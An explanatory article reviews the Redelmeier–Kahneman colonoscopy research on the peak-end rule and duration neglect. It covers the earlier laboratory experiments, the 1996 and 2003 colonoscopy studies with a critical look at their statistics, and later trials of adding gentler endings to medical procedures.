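# The Redelmeier–Kahneman colonoscopy studies: the peak-end rule and duration neglect

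## The question and the first experiments, to 1993

In the 1990s the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how patients remember the pain of colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The examination often hurts when doctors give little or no sedation. Patients reported their pain every minute during the examination and judged it as a whole afterwards. Their overall judgements tracked the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, while the length of the examination made almost no difference. Psychologists call the first pattern the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect. Kahneman had already found both in experiments with rows of numbers, short films and cold water.

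### What a painful episode adds up to

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, give the example of a patient who has a course of painful daily injections. Nine injections are worse than seven, and the difference is the pain of the eighth and ninth. Anyone who agrees has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that suffering adds up. The same applies to continuous pain. If its intensity is plotted against time, the amount of suffering is the area under the curve, so an extra stretch of pain, however mild, makes the area larger. Temporal monotonicity is the principle that adding a painful period to an episode cannot make the whole better. The counterpart for pleasure is that adding pleasant moments cannot make an episode worse.

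People do not walk around with the curve in their heads, though. They have an overall impression, and the impression may not match the area. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the different quantities names:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, as the person reports it or an instrument records it at that moment.
- Total utility is the sum (strictly, the integral) of instant utility over the whole episode.
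- Remembered utility is the person's later overall judgement of how good or bad the episode was.

"Utility" here means pleasure and pain, as it did for Jeremy Bentham. Modern economists usually mean the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which they infer from those choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin called this decision utility in 1997 and showed how it can differ from what a person experiences. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though only one of them hurt him.

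The peak-end rule is a claim about remembered utility. For pain it comes to this:

remembered pain ≈ (pain at the worst moment + pain at the end) ÷ 2

The formula does not include duration. Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that memory makes photographs, not films, since photographs do not show how long an event lasted. They define duration neglect as length having little or no *independent* effect on the later judgement. A long episode may still leave a worse memory than a short one if the pain grew while it lasted.

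The formula also conflicts with temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to an episode makes it worse overall. If a painful episode is extended with a milder period of pain, the peak stays the same and the end pain drops. Remembered pain should then fall by half of that drop, whether the added period lasts one minute or ten.

### Rows of numbers

In *Experiences Extended Across Time*, Varey and Kahneman (1992) asked people to judge somebody else's discomfort. The participants saw series of ratings from 0 to 10, which a person had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling or standing in an awkward position. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, and the discomfort supposedly stopped as soon as they ended.

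| Series | Length | Sum of ratings | Average of all ratings | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 minutes | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 minutes | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The longer series is the shorter one plus five more minutes at 4, so it is worse on any additive measure. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, report that participants judged it much less aversive. The longer series does have a lower average rating, but only by a quarter of a point, which is hard to reconcile with a large difference in judgement. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's evaluations, and adding duration raised this by only 3 percentage points.

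Those percentages come from a later reanalysis of the published data, so the rule describes these results but did not predict them. A bigger worry is that participants read about discomfort as a row of numbers instead of experiencing it. Five more minutes of discomfort added only one digit, which they could read at a glance. People who overlook duration when reading numbers might still notice it when they feel the discomfort themselves.

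### Short films

Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore turned to feelings that people had themselves. Thirty-two students at Berkeley watched 16 plotless film clips, some pleasant (a puppy with a flower, penguins diving off a glacier) and some very unpleasant (an amputation, victims of the Holocaust). Twelve of the clips came in two lengths, and each student saw six of them in the short version and six in the long. The short version was roughly the first third of the long one. The pleasant clips averaged 37 and 111 seconds, and the unpleasant ones 29 and 84. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin later gave the lengths as about 45 and 120 seconds, but the original tables give the shorter times.

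While watching each clip, the students moved a sliding knob that lit green lights for good feelings and red ones for bad, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant it had been overall by marking a visual analogue scale, a 10 cm line running from not at all to a great deal. The researchers took the most extreme knob reading as the peak and the average of the last ten seconds as the end.

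Peak and end together correlated .78 with the overall verdict for pleasant clips and .69 for aversive ones. With peak and end held constant, duration was almost uncorrelated with the verdict (.06 for pleasant clips and −.02 for aversive ones).

That near-zero figure may understate the effect of duration. A longer clip offers more chances for an extreme reading, so holding the peak constant also removes some of duration's effect. Fredrickson and Kahneman acknowledge this and put more trust in the overall pattern. Students rated the long aversive clips worse than the short ones, at 65 against 55 on the 100-millimetre line, for nearly three times the exposure. But their feelings also worsened as these clips went on, and duration correlated more strongly with the peak reading (.41) than with the final rating (.26). If the students had been adding up their feelings from moment to moment, duration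 should have had a stronger effect on the final rating than on the peak.

Scores for two of the pleasant clips violated temporal monotonicity. The long versions of the puppy clip and the clip of waves breaking on a beach got slightly lower scores than the short ones, although viewers' average feelings stayed positive throughout the waves clip and almost to the end of the puppy clip.

The films are much weaker evidence for the importance of endings. For aversive clips, the peak alone correlated .76 with viewers' overall ratings, higher than the peak and end combined, and the end added almost nothing once the peak was known. This is unsurprising, because the clips were deliberately uniform and peak and end correlated .91. The average feeling over the whole clip did not improve on the prediction from peak and end. The study is therefore good evidence that length matters little, but weaker evidence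 for the peak-end formula over other kinds of averaging.

A follow-up with 96 other students addressed two further doubts. People asked how much displeasure a film caused might reasonably describe its worst moment, and moving a knob continuously might draw attention to peaks and endings. The new group used no knob and instead ranked the clips for a videotape that should be as pleasant as possible, or as little unpleasant as possible, for other viewers. Among students who learned of the ranking only after watching, the length of the aversive clips correlated .12 with their rank, compared with .24 among those who knew beforehand. Duration had a small effect in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant at the usual threshold.

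### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Redelmeier tested whether people would act on such a memory and choose more pain over less. They recruited 32 male students, who agreed to put a hand in cold water three times. The students believed the study was about differences between the left and right hand.

In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it there for another 30 while a hidden pump slowly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most people still find unpleasant, but noticeably less so. Half the students had the short trial first and half the long one, with a seven-minute break after each. During the trials, they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The experimenters then asked them which of the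 two trials they would like to repeat as the third.

Anyone who wanted as little pain as possible should have picked the short trial. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) picked the long one.

The dial readings help to explain who chose the long trial. At 60 seconds, the readings for the two trials were nearly equal, at 8.4 and 8.3. During the extra half-minute, 21 students reported a drop of at least two points, on average from 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Five of the other eleven, who felt little or no improvement, also chose it.

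The eleven students' choices are consistent with the peak-end rule. The two trials had about the same peak and end for them, so the rule implies that they should be indifferent, and they split five to six, as evenly as eleven people can. If they had gone by total pain, none of them would have chosen the longer trial, which added half a minute of nearly undiminished cold. But eleven is a small group, and the students' own dial readings determined who was in it.

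The researchers then repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no dial, and 24 of them (65%) chose the long trial. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the repeat alone is modest support. Across both groups, 46 of 69 participants chose the long trial, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Other explanations for the choice

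On average, the students tended to remember which trial was longer, but only 17 of 32 answered correctly when asked to compare the two. Nine reported no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one. Their beliefs about length had little to do with their choices. The correlation between the two was .16, compared with .80 between their choice and their judgement of which trial had caused more discomfort overall. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues mention one student who compared the durations after choosing and muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

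Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that interviews gave no sign that any of the young men chose the longer immersion as a test of toughness, which would also explain the result. They add that every participant pulled his hand out as soon as he was allowed to. Relief was stronger after the short trial, and nobody described the last 30 seconds of the long one as a pleasure, so feeling better afterwards does not explain the preference for the long trial.

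People care about duration when something draws their attention to it, so the students' choice probably did not reflect a belief that duration is unimportant. In unpublished experiments, the researchers showed people hypothetical profiles of a long and a short trial side by side, and almost everyone chose the short one. People who judge such profiles one at a time mostly follow the peak-end rule. Nothing in the cold-water experiment drew attention to duration, and the students seem to have asked themselves only which of two memories they disliked less. The researchers call this choice a mistake. They also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel at 60 seconds, though they did not test this.

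The students tended to remember, wrongly, that the long trial was less cold at its coldest point. This result fits the peak-end formula less neatly. The gentler ending may have softened their memory of the whole trial, including the peak, which is somewhat different from averaging two accurately remembered moments.

### From the laboratory to the hospital

All of this evidence came from students and from episodes that lasted a minute or two at most. Fredrickson and Kahneman themselves warned against extrapolating from seconds and minutes to days and months. A medical procedure would not last that long, but it would involve stronger pain, endured for a medical reason, and its length would vary widely without an experimenter setting it.

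It also mattered in practice, because a patient's memory of a treatment may affect morale and the willingness to follow medical advice later. *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998) describes a survey of 18 staff at a large burn centre, 89% of whom believed that more intense pain over a shorter time leaves patients with less remembered pain. This is close to the opposite of the peak-end rule. Ariely, who had himself been a burn patient for a long time, suspected that the staff were wrong. If the peak dominates memory and duration hardly counts, patients should remember less pain when a dressing is removed slowly and less painfully than when it is ripped off quickly.

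Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues also foresaw an ethical problem, which was whether a doctor may add a period of diminishing pain to the end of a procedure if the only benefit is a better memory. Few patients would agree to that in advance. But if patients behaved like the students, most of those who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again, and experience is usually considered a better basis for consent than a description. They left open which of the two preferences should prevail. By the time their article appeared in November 1993, Redelmeier and Kahneman had collected minute-by-minute ratings from colonoscopy patients in Toronto and submitted the results for publication.

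## The two colonoscopy studies, 1996 and 2003

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones.

### Pain minute by minute

Patients rated their pain every minute during the colonoscopy and judged the whole examination about an hour afterward. They rated the "total amount of pain experienced" on a 10-point scale and ranked the colonoscopy among other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist. They also said whether they would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema, an X-ray of the bowel. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that the peak-end rule and duration neglect held for all of these later judgments.

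The average of peak and end pain correlated .67 with the overall rating, while the length of the examination correlated only .03. Examinations lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13, so they varied enough for an effect of duration to show. With a sample of this size, the true correlation with length could be as high as about .2, but that would still be far weaker than the correlation with peak and end pain.

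Patients' remembered pain correlated more strongly with pain at the worst moment than with pain at the end, defined as the last three minutes. Shadmehr (2013), a motor-control researcher who summarised the paper in detail, gives correlations of about .6 for the peak and .4 for the end.

Lithotripsy was a useful comparison because its pain began mildly and got worse, while colonoscopy tended to hurt more at the start than at the end. Redelmeier and Kahneman found that patients in both groups remembered more pain if the peak and the last few minutes had been bad, but did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant.

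Some patients rated the pain again much later. Shadmehr puts this at six months for colonoscopy and a year for lithotripsy, although Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues mentioned a second colonoscopy rating after one month in 1993. The later ratings correlated .77 with the first ones for colonoscopy and .54 for lithotripsy. Average remembered pain stayed the same for colonoscopy and rose 15% for lithotripsy. Peak and end pain together still correlated about .65 with the later ratings, so the ending did not matter only because it was fresh in the patients' minds.

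All of these correlations compare different patients, and one patient's 8 may be another's 5. Someone who gives high ratings during the examination will probably also give high ratings afterwards, which would raise the correlation between reported and remembered pain. It would not raise the correlation between duration and remembered pain, because duration is measured with a clock.

An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every 60 seconds during the examination, while the patients themselves gave no ratings. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated .71 with the patients' own later judgements. Differences in how patients use rating scales cannot explain that correlation, because the observer supplied one of the two measures. The patients also had not been rating their discomfort constantly, which might have drawn their attention to peaks and endings.

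The physicians also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings, and their judgements correlated .67 with the patients'. Like the patients, the physicians neglected duration. When the researchers asked them whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers correlated only .05 with the length of the examination. A doctor might reasonably base that answer on how intense the pain was, but according to the 1993 account, physicians' and nurses' judgements of overall discomfort were also unrelated to duration.

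### Patients A and B

Kahneman often illustrated the study with the pain curves of two patients. The numbers below come from *Chapter 35*, Margin Notes' summary of a chapter in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, except for the last column, which is derived from the others.

| | Length | Worst pain | Pain at the end | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8 minutes | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
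| Patient B | 24 minutes | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

Patient B's examination lasted three times as long as Patient A's and reached the same peak, and the area under B's curve is clearly larger. In his talk *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) said that B had every minute of pain that A had, and more. Yet A remembered the examination as much worse than B did.

The two patients illustrate the rule well but are weak evidence for it, because Redelmeier and Kahneman had 154 patients to choose from and any two people may use a pain scale differently. The correlations are the main evidence, but they don't show whether a gentler ending would have changed A's memory, since patients whose examinations end badly may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. Testing that required an experiment that randomly assigned how the examination ended.

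### The randomized trial

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports on outpatients at Wellesley Hospital in Toronto between November 1994 and December 1995. The researchers approached 733 patients, of whom 682 agreed to take part. Each patient had a sealed envelope with instructions for either the usual procedure or a modified one. The staff opened it only once the tip of the colonoscope had reached the far end of the large bowel, or the physician had decided it could go no further. Until then, nobody could treat the two groups differently, even unconsciously.

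In the modified procedure, the physician let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable, but usually less so than having the instrument move through the bowel. The staff stayed in position and behaved as before, and no one told the patients which group they were in or that anything had changed. As in the earlier study, patients rated their pain every minute. Once any drugs had worn off, they rated their total discomfort on a visual analogue scale and ranked the colonoscopy against seven other unpleasant experiences.

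| | Usual procedure (345 patients) | Modified procedure (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last 3 minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Peak pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

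The gentler ending reduced the discomfort patients remembered by half a point, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (P = .006). The rankings shifted by a similar amount (P = .002). In the modified group, 8.3% of patients ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, compared with 14.0% of the other patients.

The size of the effect is also about what the peak-end rule predicts. Averaging the peak and final pain in the table gives 5.3 for the usual procedure and 4.85 for the modified one, a gap of 0.45. The match is loose, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the half-point difference in remembered pain runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which also includes the 0.2 gap in average pain. The modified group also had slightly less pain in the first three minutes, 3.4 against 3.7, before anyone had opened an envelope. That difference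 could be chance, and it probably explains only a small part of the gap in remembered pain.

The effect was modest partly because most examinations already ended fairly gently. Final pain in the usual group averaged 2.5, well below the average for the whole procedure. A pause at the end can help most for patients like A, whose pain is still near its peak when the physician removes the instrument, but the trial was not limited to them.

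### Whether patients came back

The researchers wanted patients to remember the procedure more favorably, mainly because this might make them more willing to have another colonoscopy. Their main analysis therefore used Ontario's billing records to compare how many patients in each group returned over a median of 5.3 years. The rates were 53% against 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, so it was too small to reliably detect a difference of five.

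The abstract instead gives an odds ratio of 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96, P = .038). The odds of returning are the number of patients who return divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The researchers adjusted the ratio for three strong predictors of returning: an earlier colonoscopy, the medical reason for the examination, and abnormal findings. Before adjustment it was 1.18 (0.87 to 1.59).

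There is a good reason to adjust. By chance, the usual group contained more people who were likely to come back anyway:

- 47% had had a colonoscopy before, against 41% in the modified group.
- 27% were there for follow-up of an earlier problem, against 22%.
- 54% had abnormal findings, against 46%.

The raw comparison therefore probably understates the effect of the pause. Part of the increase is also purely mathematical, because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when an analysis includes strong predictors, even if the groups are perfectly balanced.

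Still, the adjusted result is weaker evidence than a significant difference in the raw rates would have been. The three predictors came from a stepwise regression, which keeps the variables that best predict the outcome in the data at hand. A somewhat different set could have raised the P-value from .038 to above .05. The confidence interval is also wide, running from almost no effect to nearly double the odds.

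Redelmeier and colleagues then divided the patients by how likely they were to return. Among the 426 with at most one of the three predictors, 43% of the modified group returned, compared with 32% of the usual group (P = .023). That would mean one extra return for every nine patients treated. Among the other 256, the rates were almost the same, at 72% and 71%. This makes sense if people with a strong medical reason return regardless of what they remember, while others have more of a choice.

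But the predictors that define the subgroups came from the same data, and the two effects do not differ reliably. The difference is ten percentage points, with a standard error of about seven. The memory ratings also offer little support for the explanation. The pause improved memory by 0.8 points in the patients who were likely to return and by 0.5 in those who were not, so the larger change in behaviour came with the smaller change in memory.

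The breakdown by medical reason is just as uneven. Of the patients who came because of blood in the stool, 63% returned after the modified procedure and 36% after the usual one. Among people who came for screening, the rate was 49% in both groups. The groups are small, and with seven reasons to compare, one large difference is not very surprising. The screening result is still disappointing, because the researchers had suggested that the pause might get more people to keep up with screening.

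Patients with worse memories of the colonoscopy were less likely to return. Of those who ranked it as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Pain recorded during the examination did not significantly predict returning, which fits the idea that people decide from memory. However, patients with a strong medical reason to return also remembered less discomfort on average, so medical history may account for some of the link between memory and returning.

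### Average pain and duration

The trial supports duration neglect better than it supports the peak-end formula. Remembered discomfort correlated .56 with average pain over the whole procedure, .44 with peak pain, and .33 with final pain. The paper gives no correlation for the peak-end average, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If peak and final pain were unrelated, the correlation would be about .55. They were almost certainly related, since a patient with a high peak tends to report more pain at other times too, which lowers the estimate. If they correlated at .3, for example, it would be about .48. So the peak-end average probably predicted memory somewhat less well than average pain did.

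The plain average of a patient's pain also doesn't depend on how long the pain lasted, and adding a few mild minutes at the end lowers it. Patients who remembered their average pain would therefore show duration neglect, and a gentler ending would improve their memories too.

Patients were not adding up their pain. Average pain and duration were unrelated in the trial (r = .01), and each varied from patient to patient by about half its mean, so total pain depended about equally on both. If patients had remembered the total, duration should have correlated with remembered pain about as strongly as average pain did, but its correlation was only .10. In a sample of 682, that is probably more than chance, so patients may have given duration a little weight.

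### "More pain, better memory"

People often retell the trial as proof that patients who suffered more remembered less. The online article *Duration neglect*, for instance, states that the extended group had more total discomfort and was more likely to attend a follow-up when a doctor recommended one. It omits that the difference in attendance appeared only after adjustment. The detail about doctors' recommendations did not come from the trial, since the researchers counted every return and did not know what doctors had told each patient.

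The trial did not show that the modified procedure caused more total pain. It lasted only 0.8 minutes longer on average, a difference well within chance. Multiplying average pain by duration gives a total of about 99 for the usual group and 97 for the modified group, where one unit is one point of pain for one minute. The modified group, which remembered the procedure more favorably, had the slightly lower total, but the difference is too small to be meaningful given how much individual totals vary.

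This is not surprising, because the pause added little. Three minutes at the modified group's final pain level of 1.7 come to about 5 units, or 5% of the total, and many pauses were probably shorter. In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman described the pause as about a minute. Ordinary variation in the rest of the examination easily hides an addition of that size.

The added minutes still count as extra discomfort for each patient who felt them. The right comparison is with the same patient's examination if the physician had taken the instrument out straight away. Everything before the added minutes would have been the same, so any discomfort during them increased the total. Some patients probably did feel nothing, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe the period as mildly uncomfortable and certainly worse than having the instrument out. So it is fair to say that a little extra discomfort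 improved the average memory. But the researchers did not record more pain in the group with the better memories. They could make that kind of comparison in the cold-water experiment, where each student had both trials.

### Sedation

Most patients in the trial received midazolam, a sedative that also weakens memory for what happens while it is active, and meperidine, an opioid painkiller. Only 12% of the usual group and 10% of the modified group received no drugs.

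Because patients were randomly assigned, the two groups received similar drugs in similar doses, so sedation cannot explain why one group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. Adjusting for the drugs left the ratings at 4.9 and 4.4. Randomization does not show whether the pause would work equally well in patients who are fully awake. If midazolam blurs the middle of an examination, the last few minutes may count for more than they otherwise would. Roughly 75 patients had no drugs, and duration hardly correlated with their memories either (.01 for the rating and .12 for the ranking). But Redelmeier and colleagues do not report the effect of the pause in these patients, and the group would have been too small to show much.

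Sedation probably does not explain duration neglect, because the physicians in the first study were not sedated and also ignored duration. It is harder now to find out how much the drugs added to the effect of the ending, since colonoscopy is no longer painful, as Kahneman remarked in 2010.

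## Tests of the rule in other settings, 1998 to 2026

After the cold-water experiment, Schreiber and Kahneman studied unpleasant sounds. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, cite Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) as a source for the peak-end rule. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the colonoscopy trial, but doctors have since tried the same idea in other examinations. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, names two, cystoscopy and the Pap smear.

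### Gentler endings

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique* (2021) reports on 82 patients having their first cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a thin camera. For 37 of them, the doctor left the instrument motionless in the bladder for two minutes at the end. These patients had an average pain score afterwards of 12.0, against 23.2 for the other 45 (P = .039), and also reported less anxiety.

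In *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 266 women in Taiwan to the usual Pap smear or a modified one, in which the clinician held the speculum still for another 15 seconds before removing it. The women were behind a privacy curtain and did not know about the extra step, according to NY Headache's *How to reduce pain recollection*. Five minutes later, the modified group rated their pain at 2.1 out of 10, compared with 3.1 in the usual group. The difference was about half a standard deviation, more than twice the effect in the colonoscopy trial. The modified group also remembered less pain a year later and was more willing to have another test.

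A Swedish exercise trial had a different result. Elmberg and Ekström (2020), in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, studied 92 patients who cycled against increasing resistance until they had to stop. About half then cycled for two more minutes at roughly half the load. Their breathlessness at the end was about one point lower on a 10-point scale, but half an hour later the two groups remembered almost the same amount of breathlessness.

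| Procedure | Added at the end | Remembered, usual ending | Remembered, gentler ending | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Up to 3 minutes | 4.9 | 4.4 | 10% |
| Cystoscopy | 2 minutes | 23.2 | 12.0 | 48% |
| Pap smear | 15 seconds | 3.1 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Exercise test | 2 minutes | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4% |

Under the peak-end rule, these reductions in remembered pain can't exceed half. If a procedure stops at its most painful moment, remembered pain equals the peak, and a completely painless ending would halve it. Most procedures don't stop at their worst moment, so most reductions should be much smaller. The cystoscopy reduction is almost exactly half, which seems high for a real examination. The groups were small and patients filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the modified examinations may have hurt less from the start. The true effect of the pause is probably smaller than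 the reported reduction.

The exercise trial is only weak evidence against the rule. Under the rule, a one-point drop at the end should lower the remembered score by half a point, but Elmberg and Ekström planned the trial to detect a full-point difference. Their 95% confidence interval, which runs from a 0.9-point reduction to a 0.45-point increase, includes the expected half-point reduction.

Their second analysis is harder to reconcile with the rule. Among the 47 patients with the easier ending, each extra point of peak breathlessness was associated with a 0.75-point increase in remembered breathlessness, while each extra point at the end was associated with a change of −0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.25). The rule implies an increase of 0.5 for both. One possible explanation is that all patients then had about ten minutes of recovery. If they counted the recovery as part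 of the test, the test ended gently for both groups.

The Pap smear trial is the best of the three newer trials, though Evers (2023), in *Adverse effects of painful diagnostic tests*, describes other mechanisms that could affect remembered pain. One is the nocebo effect, in which expecting pain makes it worse. This can't easily explain a difference between randomly assigned groups if the women didn't know which procedure they were getting. Another is priming, in which one experience affects the response to the next. A calm last few seconds might affect a rating given five minutes later, but is less likely to affect one given a year later.

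The seconds added in the trial were meant to be painless, so it does not show that people prefer more pain to less. An experiment by Finn comes closer to the cold-water study. According to *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), participants learned a list of difficult English-Spanish word pairs and a longer list with just as many difficult pairs followed by some easier ones. They remembered the longer list as less difficult and less uncomfortable, and preferred to repeat it.

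Yen and colleagues measured women's willingness to return but not whether they did. National Taiwan University Hospital began a larger trial in March 2026 to measure actual return, and WhichTrial's *Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation* gives December 2030 as the expected completion date. About 248 women will take part, enough to detect a rise in three-year screening participation from 30% to 50%, according to FindATrial's *Improving the Pap test experience to boost cervical screening participation*. Planning for a rise that large is optimistic, because the unadjusted difference in return rates in the colonoscopy trial was only five percentage points. A trial of this size would probably miss a difference that small.

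The rule has less support in pleasant experiences. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that trick-or-treaters were happier with a chocolate bar alone than with the same bar followed by bubblegum. In *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019), Mah and Bernstein tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people rated a Mars bar at 5.72 out of 7 and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76. The data favoured no effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. But receiving two sweets takes almost no time, as Mah and Bernstein point out, and people rated them straight away, so the result is weak evidence about longer pleasant experiences.

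### Peak and end against the average

Peak, end and average pain tend to rise together, so a high correlation of peak and end pain with people's later ratings can't show that they base those ratings on the two moments.

Hsu and colleagues encountered this in an experiment with 401 university students. They modelled it on the 1996 colonoscopy study but replaced the examination with mental arithmetic. Students added numbers on a screen in five to nine blocks of about a minute each, and rated their discomfort after every block. The hardest block was always somewhere in the middle, so the peak did not have to coincide with the end. A few minutes after finishing, students rated their total discomfort.

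| Score | Correlation with remembered discomfort |
|---|---|
| Peak | .84 |
| End | .76 |
| Average | .86 |
| Length of the task | −.03 |

Because the researchers assigned the length at random, this is good evidence for duration neglect, at least over this range. But the average predicted as well as the peak did. When Hsu and colleagues put the scores into one regression, adding the average slightly improved the prediction from peak and end. They note that the same happened in the 1996 study.

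Liersch and McKenzie found that a minority of participants could make a whole group appear to follow the peak-end rule. They gave 37 students the same kind of number lists that Varey and Kahneman had started with and got nearly the same results, with a correlation of .89 between the old and new average ratings. Across the group, the students' ratings correlated .84 with the peak-end average and .87 with the plain average. But when Liersch and McKenzie looked at each student separately, the plain average best described 59% of them and the peak-end average only 19%. Without that 19%, the group's correlation with the peak-end average fell to .63, while its correlation with the plain average rose to .95.

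Even this result changed with a small detail of the display. Another 38 students saw the same numbers followed by empty boxes, which showed how long an episode could have lasted. The peak-end average best described 58% of them and the plain average 29%. Empty boxes probably have little to do with how people remember pain, so neither split deserves much weight. Still, the group correlations that first supported the formula are weaker evidence than they seemed.

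Small studies of other experiences have had mixed results. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film. The most pleasant moment best predicted how students rated their overall feelings straight afterwards, explaining 42% of the variance, compared with 29% for the average across the film. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, explaining 46%, compared with 29% for the peak-end score.

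But the students' ratings all came from memory. After watching the film, they retold it, rated it overall, and then rated each part. The peak-end score also used the most pleasant moment, while Fredrickson and Kahneman had used the most extreme one, pleasant or unpleasant. These will often be different moments in a film with a murder. Strijbosch and colleagues tested the most unpleasant moment separately, and it did not predict the overall rating either.

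Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, got the opposite result with 32 students using a vocabulary app. The peak-end score correlated .76 with the overall rating, and the average correlated only .31. Like the earlier ratings, these were reconstructed, but from a replay of the screen. In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added brighter colours and cartoon figures to the page that announced the task was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Either change improved the overall rating, but each helped less when the other was present.

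Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* Peak and end together correlated .58 with later evaluations (95% confidence interval .49 to .66), explaining about a third of the variance. The effect of duration was "essentially nil". Peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the mildest moment or the overall trend did, but the average did about as well. Because peak-end scores and averages overlap so much, more correlations of this kind are unlikely to show which better explains the evaluations.

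A better test is to change the order of the moments and keep everything else the same. Ariely had already done this in 1998. He put a heated probe on the forearms of 20 people and varied the temperature between 45°C and 48°C over 10 or 14 seconds. Some patterns were mirror images of each other. For instance, a trial that got steadily hotter had the same peak, average and length as one that got steadily cooler. If people remembered only the average, they should have rated the two the same.

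Ariely converted each person's ratings to a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Heat patterns that ended hot scored 10 points higher than their mirror images, which had the same temperatures in reverse order. The same temperature may not feel equally painful at the start and end of a trial, but Ariely got a similar result in a second experiment, where he squeezed the fingers of 40 people in a vise and their moment-by-moment ratings closely followed the pressure.

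The second experiment also showed that giving running ratings affects the result. Each person did one set of trials with running ratings and one without. When people only judged the pain afterwards, they rated rising pressure 10.6 points higher than falling pressure. When they also rated it from moment to moment, the gap shrank to 3.8 points. Ariely suggests that people then based their overall judgement partly on the numbers they had just given, which pulled it towards the average. If so, studies that collect running ratings, including those on colonoscopy, may overstate how much the average matters when people give no such ratings.

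This still does not prove that the last moment has a special weight. Tully and Meyvis argue in *Questioning the End Effect* (2016) that endings are not inherently over-weighted. In Ariely's heat patterns, the heat had always been rising before a hot ending, so people may have reacted to the direction of change. In the vise experiment, the rate of change in the second half predicted overall ratings better than the final intensity did. It is safe to say that a painful episode leaves a better memory if the pain eases towards the end. Whether the final moment matters in itself, or only as part of that easing, is still open.

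### When duration counts

Ariely's experiments also showed limits to duration neglect. With constant heat, 14 seconds felt no worse than 10, except at the lowest temperature, which some people did not find painful until it had lasted a while. When the heat changed, people rated longer trials as worse. In the vise experiment, lengthening a trial from 10 to 40 seconds raised its pain rating by 5.5 points when the pressure changed and by 2.4 when it was constant. Ariely tentatively suggested that people get used to constant pain, so the extra seconds hurt less.

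Quadrupling the duration changed ratings by at most about half a standard deviation, while reversing the order of the same pressures changed them by about a whole one. Duration had a real effect, but a far smaller one than if people had simply added up the pain.

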